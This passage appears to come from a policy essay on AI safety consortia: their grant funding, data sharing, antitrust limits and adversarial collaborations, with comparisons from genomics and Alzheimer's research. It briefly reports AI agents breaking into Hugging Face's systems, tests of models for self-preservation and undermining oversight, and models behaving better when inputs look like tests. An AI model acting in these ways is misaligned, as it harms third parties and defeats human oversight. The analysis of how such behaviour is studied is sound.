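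According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first round of money went in 2024 to researchers whom the fund had approached. Meridian did not hold an open competition. Inviting researchers is quick, but the organisers are likely to approach people they already know, and a researcher with a rival theory has no chance to apply.

The second round had open calls, each on a theme the fund had chosen in advance. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biosecurity, planned eight to ten grants across biosecurity and cybersecurity. Evaluators considered eight criteria, including impact, feasibility, the team's qualifications and ethics, but the call gave no weights. The fund promised that views critical of the funders would not disqualify a proposal.

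The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed the winners in December 2025, nearly 11 months after the deadline for biosecurity proposals. Judging by their titles, eight of the 11 projects concern biology, cyberattacks or other ways people could exploit a model. Apollo Research won a grant to detect scheming by AI agents, which is closer to the misalignment account, and two other projects study groups of interacting AI systems. None of the titles mentions competition between developers or discrimination. The fund's themes had excluded most projects on those subjects before anyone applied, so the reviewers may still have treated every applicant fairly.

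Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has managed the fund directly since then. This removed an outside organisation between the companies and the researchers, so an applicant who wants to expose a weakness in a company's model must now apply to a body whose board may include that company. The FMF's *AI Safety Fund* says that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. As of September 2026, the FMF's *Publications* page listed no new grants.

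### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project covers a wider range of methods but a narrower range of causes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. This fits the ten-unit example, in which the first money for a neglected approach does more than extra money for a popular one. AISI arranged the topics by academic discipline and warned applicants that a longer description did not mean a topic was more important.

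UK AISI's *How to apply* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describe how it chose the projects:

1. Staff checked that applicants were eligible. Research sponsors, who are UK AISI experts, then judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.
2. Applicants on the shortlist worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve their plans and budgets.
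3. A separate panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations. The sponsors could not sit on it, because they might favour projects they had helped to write.
4. A selection board made the funding decisions.

Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms; some, for example, were willing to fund for-profit companies. The funders therefore shared the work of finding and checking projects without having to agree on every grant. The rules favor neither theory nor experiment, and neither quick nor long-term results.

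UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 proposals were shortlisted, so about one in eight applicants made the shortlist, and more than half of those were funded. Most rejections therefore came at the first stage, where the sponsors judged short proposals. If the sponsors shared a blind spot, the independent panel could not correct it, because it never saw the proposals they had rejected.

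The winners take different approaches. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study how incentives and information affect AI behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will try to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, is one of seven expert advisers the UK AI Security Institute lists for the Alignment Project. The other six are Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln, Buck Shlegeris, Marcelo Mattar and Sydney Levine, whose place was still to be confirmed. The advisers guide the project's research focus, while the panel and the selection board handle applications. Under the rules, assessors take conflicts of interest into account. But the guidance for applicants doesn't name the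 members of the panel or the board, so outsiders cannot easily check how separate the three groups are.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, for reasons close to Kitcher's. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside researchers should do "uncorrelated work" in case the methods that now dominate the field stop working as AI improves. OpenAI was therefore paying for research that allows for the failure of its own approach. It says that its money did not influence the selection and only allowed the project to fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed.

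The grants suit approaches that can make progress with a few people in a few months. They would not meet a threshold like the one Resolution describes. Resolution's promised $160 million is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire fund. A mathematician with a new idea is probably better off with the Alignment Project, while a team that needs large models and dozens of staff needs a much bigger funder.

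Neither joint fund has had to decide how much misalignment matters compared with misuse. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have given money to both. The split between causes depends on how much each backer gives to each fund, and nobody has to justify the total. UK AISI also separates its own programmes by theme. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund for problems such as cyberattacks and misuse, and a programme of 20 projects on risks to wider systems such as financial markets and healthcare.

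### The dispute over Alzheimer's research

Alzheimer's disease is the best-known case in which researchers have complained that a leading theory receives too much funding. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, is that the disease begins when protein fragments called beta-amyloid build up in the brain. Rival theories give a larger role to other proteins, inflammation, infections or failures in how cells produce energy.

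In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the health news site STAT. They told her that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had for decades influenced which studies received grants, which papers appeared in leading journals and who got tenure. Their accounts are similar enough to take seriously. But researchers often blame reviewers when their proposals fail, and we cannot tell from the interviews how many of the rejected projects deserved money.

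The budget figures are also hard to interpret. Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that the NIH was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mention amyloid, around half of its Alzheimer's funding. A project can mention amyloid while testing another hypothesis, so the share spent on testing the amyloid hypothesis was probably lower. When Pei-Pei Liu and colleagues sorted Alzheimer's drug trials by hypothesis in 2019, about 22% tested the amyloid hypothesis, more than any other. Fewer than 1% tested the idea that viruses contribute to the disease.

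Defenders of the hypothesis reply that it attracted money because it had the best evidence. Rare mutations that increase the production of harmful amyloid cause Alzheimer's at an early age. People with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, also tend to develop the disease early. After many drugs had failed, researchers reported in late 2022 that lecanemab, which removes amyloid, had slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial. Critics point out that the difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and that the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain.

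Lecanemab's success makes the amyloid hypothesis more believable, but it doesn't show that funders divided the money well. In the ten-unit example, funders who were 80% sure of amyloid should still have given its rivals about a fifth of the budget, even if amyloid later turned out to be the whole explanation. If every amyloid drug had failed, that alone would not have proved that funders were foolish to back the strongest theory first.

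Some of the concentration of funding is justified because some trials need a minimum budget to produce useful results. The lecanemab trial enrolled nearly 1,800 people, and a trial with a tenth of the budget would not have been useful. But early studies of infection or inflammation cost far less, and funding a few of them would hardly have delayed the large trials. Researchers with rival theories could use the open data of a large Alzheimer's consortium, but they still needed grants to run new experiments.

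Begley's interviewees complained mainly about who did the judging. If they were right, extra funders would have helped only by using different reviewers. A panel that averages its scores can reject a study of viruses even when one member thinks it is the best proposal of the year. Under the S-process, that member could have paid for a pilot study without persuading anyone else.

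## How do competing members share data, models and findings?

A grant pays for new results, but other members benefit only if the researchers share them. Members also hold material that nobody else can study, such as unreleased models, records of attacks and scores from private tests. Competing members have commercial reasons to keep this material private, and disagreement about causes makes sharing even harder.

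### What to collect and what to publish

Suppose a user spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to attack a power station, and the developer agrees to report the case to its consortium. A member worried about misuse wants the user's prompts and an expert's check of the instructions, while one worried about misalignment wants the model's written reasoning and details of its training. Collecting all this is expensive, and companies often delete records they see no use for, so which evidence is kept will depend largely on the developer's own view of the danger.

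Members also disagree about what is dangerous to publish. Someone who fears misuse will want to keep a jailbreak secret until every developer has fixed it. Someone who fears misalignment may worry more about publishing tests for deception, because models trained on web text may learn about the tests and recognise them. A critic of the AI race might want to publish both to put pressure on the companies, but withhold any discovery that makes models more capable. If the consortium let each of them block one kind of material, it would publish very little.

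A shared result may be useful to only some members. For example, if a model refuses all 500 dangerous requests in a test, a member who fears misuse will be more reassured than one who suspects that the model recognised the test. Sharing the full transcripts helps more than sharing only the score, because each member can analyse them to answer its own questions.

### Secrets, lawsuits and free riders

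Companies would hesitate to share even if they agreed about causes. Transcripts can contain users' private information, and a model's internals are among its developer's most valuable secrets. A company that admits a weakness may lose customers, and an injured customer's lawyer could use the admission to show that the company knew about the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, warns that sharing quickly loses value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors.

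Another problem is free riding. Suppose six companies each discover one serious jailbreak a month, and every jailbreak works on all six companies' models. If they all share, each company can fix six problems after finding only one. But a company that keeps its own discovery quiet can still fix all six while its rivals can fix only five, so withholding gives it the safest product. The others can stop this by cutting off a company that never contributes, but only if they can tell that it had something to share.

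### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the FMF's members signed a voluntary agreement to share some of this material with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
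- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about who might attack and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

The FMF had already tried a simpler approach, helping to alert researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

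The main legal safeguard limits how a company may use what it receives. The issue brief names nine permitted purposes, including threat detection, evaluations, safety research and safer training. A company could use another's jailbreaks to train its own model to refuse them, but not to persuade a rival's customers to switch. The FMF also says that its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its announcements don't explain how these systems work or how anyone would catch a company that broke the rules.

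In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. By May the Forum was claiming concrete improvements across its six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

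The FMF is the only source for these claims. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside index of AI companies' safety practices, called how members were carrying out and using the agreement "unclear". The February update partly addressed this by naming the kinds of material shared, but it left out how much members had shared, which of them had contributed, and what they had fixed as a result. The FMF has good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it could publish how many items members share each year, how many firms contribute, and how long a flaw typically takes to fix.

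The FMF plans to try the exchange with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is also exploring ways to share with governments. More participants would find more flaws, but each would be another place from which a jailbreak could leak. The free-riding problem would also grow, since participants who never contribute are harder to notice in a larger group.

### What the categories leave out

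The three categories fit the misuse account best, because they mostly concern attackers and what attackers could do with a model. They cover misalignment only partly. Autonomy counts as a capability of concern, but researchers who fear misalignment also care about what a model tends to do. If a developer found that its model behaved better whenever its inputs looked like a test, the developer could reasonably argue that the agreement did or did not cover the finding.

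The agreement covers neither competition between developers nor ordinary deployment failures. A member doesn't have to tell the others that it cut its testing from six weeks to two, or that its hiring tool rejects older applicants. The FMF says the narrow scope brings together the teams that can fix a given problem, which is probably true. But a consortium whose shared data mostly concern misuse may learn more about misuse than about anything else, and then wrongly treat the amount of evidence as a sign that misuse is the main danger.

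The issue brief also distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set threshold of severity. The FMF thinks most near misses should be shared voluntarily. It warns that companies will tell one another less if doing so can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. That concern is reasonable, but the FMF's approach would also let its members withhold many near misses from regulators.

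Other industries have found ways around this choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and considers how near-miss reports, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. Pilots in the United States have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar arrangement for AI would need a body that neither regulates the companies nor belongs to them.

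### Two companies test each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other access to their models for safety testing in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its own tests, and both published their findings on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own.

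Both companies tested only models that were already public. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) names Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's side, and o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 among OpenAI's. Anthropic ran its tests with some of the models' external safeguards disabled. Such a safeguard might be a filter that blocks a dangerous answer after the model has written it. Turning it off lets testers see how the model itself behaves, but not how often a customer would see the dangerous answer.

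Bowman and colleagues ran tests that covered more than one causal account. They checked whether models would help people do harm, which matters most to people who focus on misuse. They also checked whether models would try to preserve themselves and whether they could undermine human oversight, which matter more to people who fear misalignment. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, but the tests raised clear concerns about some models.

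The results cannot be used to rank the two companies. Each chose tests it had developed in-house and knew its own models better than its rival's, so a model might score badly partly because the testers didn't know how to use it. The scenarios were also simulations, and a model that does something harmful in one might not do it in real use. The findings also came too late to warn anyone about a model before its release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when they came out.

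The exchange still had one advantage over the FMF's system because outsiders could read the findings. Each company let a competitor publicly describe its products' faults, and researchers elsewhere could disagree with the interpretation.

The two companies later discussed making the arrangement more formal. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. Under the terms described in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would test the other's commercial models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Neither could keep the other's data, which might make it hard to recheck a disputed result.

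Rai and Fladgate both described the negotiations as current. But *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a summary of The Information's story by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, placed them earlier in 2026. SBS also said it was unclear whether the companies had completed the deal before July, when unreleased OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

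A deal limited to commercial models would not have covered those agents anyway. Elon Musk has proposed a form of peer review in which rival developers test one another's models before release. That would give earlier warnings, but it would also show competitors a product before it went on sale. Even government testers cannot count on such access. Fladgate reported that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's institute for pre-release testing.

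### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all the DNA in a human cell, met in Bermuda to plan the work and agreed to share data far more openly. American funders had previously let researchers wait up to six months before releasing their data. The British biologist John Sulston and his American colleague Robert Waterston argued for releasing them almost immediately, as they already did in their work on a small worm.

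The meeting agreed on three rules:

- Laboratories would automatically release any assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within a day.
- They would submit finished sequences to public databases immediately.
- The whole human sequence would be in the public domain, free for anyone to use in research or product development.

People supported these rules for different reasons, as in the agreements Sunstein described. In a 2018 history, Kathryn Maxson Jones, Rachel Ankeny and Robert Cook-Deegan explain that daily release helped laboratories coordinate their work and check its quality. Daily release also addressed the fear that gene patents would hold back science.

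Funders were the main enforcers of the data-release rules. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about 90% of the human sequencing and made rapid release a condition of funding. Germany, Japan and France had existing or planned policies that conflicted with the rules, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. The funders of an AI consortium could impose a similar condition on universities. They would have much less influence over a company that pays its own researchers and contributes its models voluntarily.

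Laboratories that released their sequences openly risked having others analyse the data and publish first. Celera, a private company competing to sequence the human genome, used the public project's data while restricting access to its own. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, scientists and funders reaffirmed early release but asked users to let the producers publish the first large analysis of their own data. The arrangement relied mostly on courtesy, though journal editors and reviewers could help.

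Celera's restrictions also let researchers measure the value of openness. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first and controlled for up to two years with genes that were public from the start. She reported in 2013 that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. Celera's genes might have differed from the others to begin with, so Williams also looked at how research on the same genes changed once they became public. Her findings are stronger evidence than a count of downloads because she estimated what would have happened under different access rules.

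Genome data was easier to share than AI safety data, for two reasons. Geneticists who disagreed about what a gene did could still agree on its sequence, whereas AI researchers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it contains a lie. Most sequences were also harmless to publish, but publishing a jailbreak within a day of finding it could help criminals before developers had time to respond.

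### One dataset for opposed theories

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) is a closer match, because its users disagree about what causes the disease. It began in 2004 under Michael Weiner of the University of California, San Francisco. The NIH paid for most of the first phase, and drug companies and charities paid for the rest. Researchers followed about 800 people, some healthy and others with memory problems or Alzheimer's, using brain scans, memory tests and samples of blood and spinal fluid.

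ADNI releases its data without an embargo, so the scientists who collect them get no head start. To get access, applicants explain who they are and what they plan to study, and a committee reviews the request. They agree not to identify participants or pass the data on, to report on their work each year, and to credit ADNI in their papers. The committee checks manuscripts for that credit before publication but does not judge their scientific conclusions, so it can't use the check to protect a favoured theory. Users who break the agreement can lose access.

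ADNI has stricter rules for samples of blood and spinal fluid because they run out. A separate committee decides who gets them, and researchers must return their measurements to ADNI for others to use. An AI consortium could similarly make transcripts available to any approved researcher and have a committee allocate limited time on an unreleased model.

Gina Kolata reported in the *New York Times* in 2010 that users had downloaded the complete ADNI dataset more than 3,200 times and sets of brain images almost a million times. Downloads show interest more than scientific value, but researchers with different theories have also published findings from the data. In 2016, Yasser Iturria-Medina and colleagues analysed more than 7,700 ADNI brain images and concluded that problems with blood flow appear before the buildup of amyloid, the protein at the centre of the field's funding dispute. In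 2017, Michael Donohue and colleagues used ADNI data to show that healthy people with high levels of amyloid later declined faster on memory and thinking tests.

Sharing the data did not settle the argument, partly because earlier choices affected what the data could show. ADNI excluded people with signs of substantial vascular disease to get a clearer view of Alzheimer's. That was sensible for many purposes, but it left out some of the patients of most interest to researchers who attribute the disease to blood vessel problems. ADNI also measured amyloid from the beginning, while researchers who suspected an infection had to apply for samples and test them. An AI safety consortium could reduce this problem by asking supporters of each causal account, before data collection starts, what data they would need.

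| | Human Genome Project | ADNI | FMF agreement | OpenAI–Anthropic exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What participants share | DNA sequences | Scans, test results and samples | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Access to released models, and test results |
| Who can use it | Anyone | Approved researchers who sign an agreement | Member firms | Each company tests the other's models; anyone can read the findings |
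| When | Preferably within a day | Without an embargo | No public deadline | Findings came out after a few months |
| Enforcement | Conditions on grants | A committee can end access | Limits on use; checks not public | Voluntary cooperation |
| Evidence of use | More research on genes that were open | Downloads, and studies supporting rival theories | The FMF's own statements | Published reports |

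### Why competition law matters

In the United States, rivals who share too much or agree on too much can break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering the companies' reasons. For most others, they apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

An agreement to slow down looks like an agreement to restrict output. Suppose four companies could each release a better model in January, but they all agree to wait until March. Customers go two months without the better model, and no company risks losing customers to a rival in the meantime. An oil cartel gains from cutting production in a similar way.

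A safety motive may not protect competitors from antitrust law. American engineers once had a professional rule against competitive bidding, which they defended by arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Joint safety research can also hide a less admirable agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the carmakers settled.

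A law that Congress passed in 1984 and later extended gives research consortia some protection from antitrust suits. Courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government pays only actual damages if it loses, instead of the triple damages that plaintiffs can normally claim. Joint research on a jailbreak is therefore much safer legally than a joint decision about when to release a model.

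Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, makes a similar distinction. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack. The same reasoning should cover much of what the FMF's members exchange, but it does not clearly cover discussions of development speed, training investment or release dates.

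Some consortium decisions would fall between these cases. If members develop a test for biological dangers and share the scores, they are probably doing ordinary joint research. If they also agree that nobody will release a model that scores above 50, they are using the test to limit output. Competition law therefore most restricts members who think the race between developers is the main cause of danger, because their preferred remedy is an agreement to slow down. Members who fear misuse can get much of what they want by sharing information.

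### The dispute over a waiver

Antitrust concerns about coordination between AI developers came up before the disputes of September 2026. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown and asked the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least allow them. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

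OpenAI thought the companies could start without a waiver. Its spokesperson said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google since July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver for such talks, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Amodei and OpenAI may disagree less than this suggests. Without a waiver, companies can probably discuss how to test a model, but agreeing on a common schedule for slowing down is much riskier.

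The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to the request itself. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. He argued that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected, arguing that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver.

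This objection is strongest against a broad exemption, which some of the companies may have requested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver limited to specified safety discussions, with a government observer and published minutes, would give the companies fewer chances to protect their market share.

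On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. They also claim that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to act together, because four executives can each say that slower progress would be wise without having made a deal.

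Government guidance might be enough for most research consortia. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Companies can also ask the department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers', although a judge might find it persuasive.

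Amodei has since emphasized legislation more. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that in late November he suggested mandatory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. A company that pauses because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals, and American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford the costs more easily than small ones.

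Congress had passed no such law by the end of November. A company could still delay its own model without breaking competition law if it decided alone.

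## Can joint experiments settle disagreements about causes?

Two members of a consortium can read the same transcript from an AI model and draw opposite conclusions, partly because each decides what the transcript means only after reading it. An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this by having people with opposed theories design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each theory.

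The opponents first look for an experiment for which their theories predict different results. Each side writes down the result it expects and what it would conclude from a different one. A neutral arbiter keeps these predictions, runs the experiment and holds the data. The two sides then publish the results together, along with any remaining disagreements.

Members running a joint experiment need to agree on the method beforehand because researchers can analyze the same data in many ways. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2025) cites studies in which analysts working on the same dataset often reached different conclusions. One of them, a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, had 29 teams use the same football records to test whether referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

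### Kahneman's rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the method its name and its best-known rules. He tried it with a critic, Ralph Hertwig, and an arbiter, Barbara Mellers. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a problem involving Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who is bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. In the 1980s, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

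Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused some of these errors. If someone says "we invited friends and colleagues", they mean everyone in either group. He expected the error to disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda "are bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman expected it to remain. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman put the question to students in three experiments, reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Different students gave the two estimates in each row of the table.

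| Experiment | Unrelated items on the page | Average estimate for bank tellers | Average estimate for bank tellers who are also active feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five, which students ranked first | 14.3 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second. None of the three had expected the unrelated items to matter so much. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people avoid the error in some conditions. The two men still disagreed about what goes on in people's minds.

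Mellers and colleagues drew up eight rules from this experience. These matter most for a consortium:

- The opponents look for results that would change their minds at least a little, and say beforehand how they would explain a result they did not expect. The arbiter records this, so nobody can misremember it.
- They accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
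- The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
- Everyone signs the article, but the two sides write separate discussions if they still disagree. Kahneman described this as writing in two voices.
- They work to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

An AI consortium would find the rule about data the hardest to follow, because a company that disliked the early results could cut off access to its model. The members would need a contract that guarantees access until the study ends.

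The method was older than Kahneman thought. He and his co-authors acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already used a similar one with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether people work harder for goals they help to set. Their 1988 study is a rare success. The three found that Latham had explained the reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had simply told people what their goals were. Joint experiments may work best on disputes like this one, where a difference in method produced the conflicting results.

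### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium tested two theories whose supporters disagreed about the basic nature of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it widely, with a large role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's power to influence itself. IIT's supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly toward the back of the brain.

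The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the project. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Leading supporters of both theories co-signed it, including Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch for IIT. Researchers who backed neither theory collected and analysed the data.

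Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letter shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity in three ways because each has a weakness. Functional MRI, used on 120 people, locates activity well but responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography, used on 102, detects the brain's magnetic fields quickly but locates them less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes are fast and precise but cover only parts of the brain.

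| Question | Workspace prediction | IIT prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex holds it too | Mainly at the back, and prefrontal data add nothing | Both regions distinguished faces from objects. Only the back reliably showed which way a face was pointing, and prefrontal data added nothing |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | A burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture is there | The prefrontal cortex responded at the start but not at the end. Some areas at the back stayed active, but information about the direction of a face faded |
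| Which regions synchronise? | Areas at the back with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Areas at the back with one another, for as long as the picture is there | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory. An exploratory one found brief links that fit the workspace theory |

The missing burst at the end was the most serious problem for the workspace theory. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although the same method detected it at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. For IIT, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony. That evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

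Ferrante and colleagues named no winner, and each side published its own interpretation. IIT's supporters thought the results confirmed their main claim, that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony to the shortage of electrodes, and suggested that it might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The workspace theory's defenders emphasised the burst at the start in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, and said it came in the predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds. But Ferrante and colleagues give the prediction as 300 to 500 milliseconds. A written record lets others see when someone stretches a prediction afterwards, though it cannot prevent it.

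The public argument was much less polite. The consortium announced its first results in New York in June 2023, and Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that neither theory won outright. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that news reports had presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory when the experiment had not tested its central claims.

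The signatories were right about the experiment's limits. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core. But the same limit applies to the workspace theory, so it is a poor reason to call only IIT unscientific. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), a scientist involved in another adversarial collaboration considers the charge unwarranted but also criticises the defence that IIT's supporters offered.

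The opponents accomplished a great deal without agreeing. Besides the registered predictions, the project produced three sets of brain recordings, and *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes one that other researchers can now use. The cooperation also continued after the quarrel. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the two theories in primates and mice, again with thresholds for passing and failing. Their co-authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory.

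### Forecasters who disagree about AI

In 2022 a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why they disagreed about AI. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The concerned participants were all specialists, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

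Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much toward the other. Participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

They also looked for questions that would divide them, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. Each person estimated the chance of a "yes", the risk if the answer was "yes", and the risk if it was "no". The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they learned the answer.

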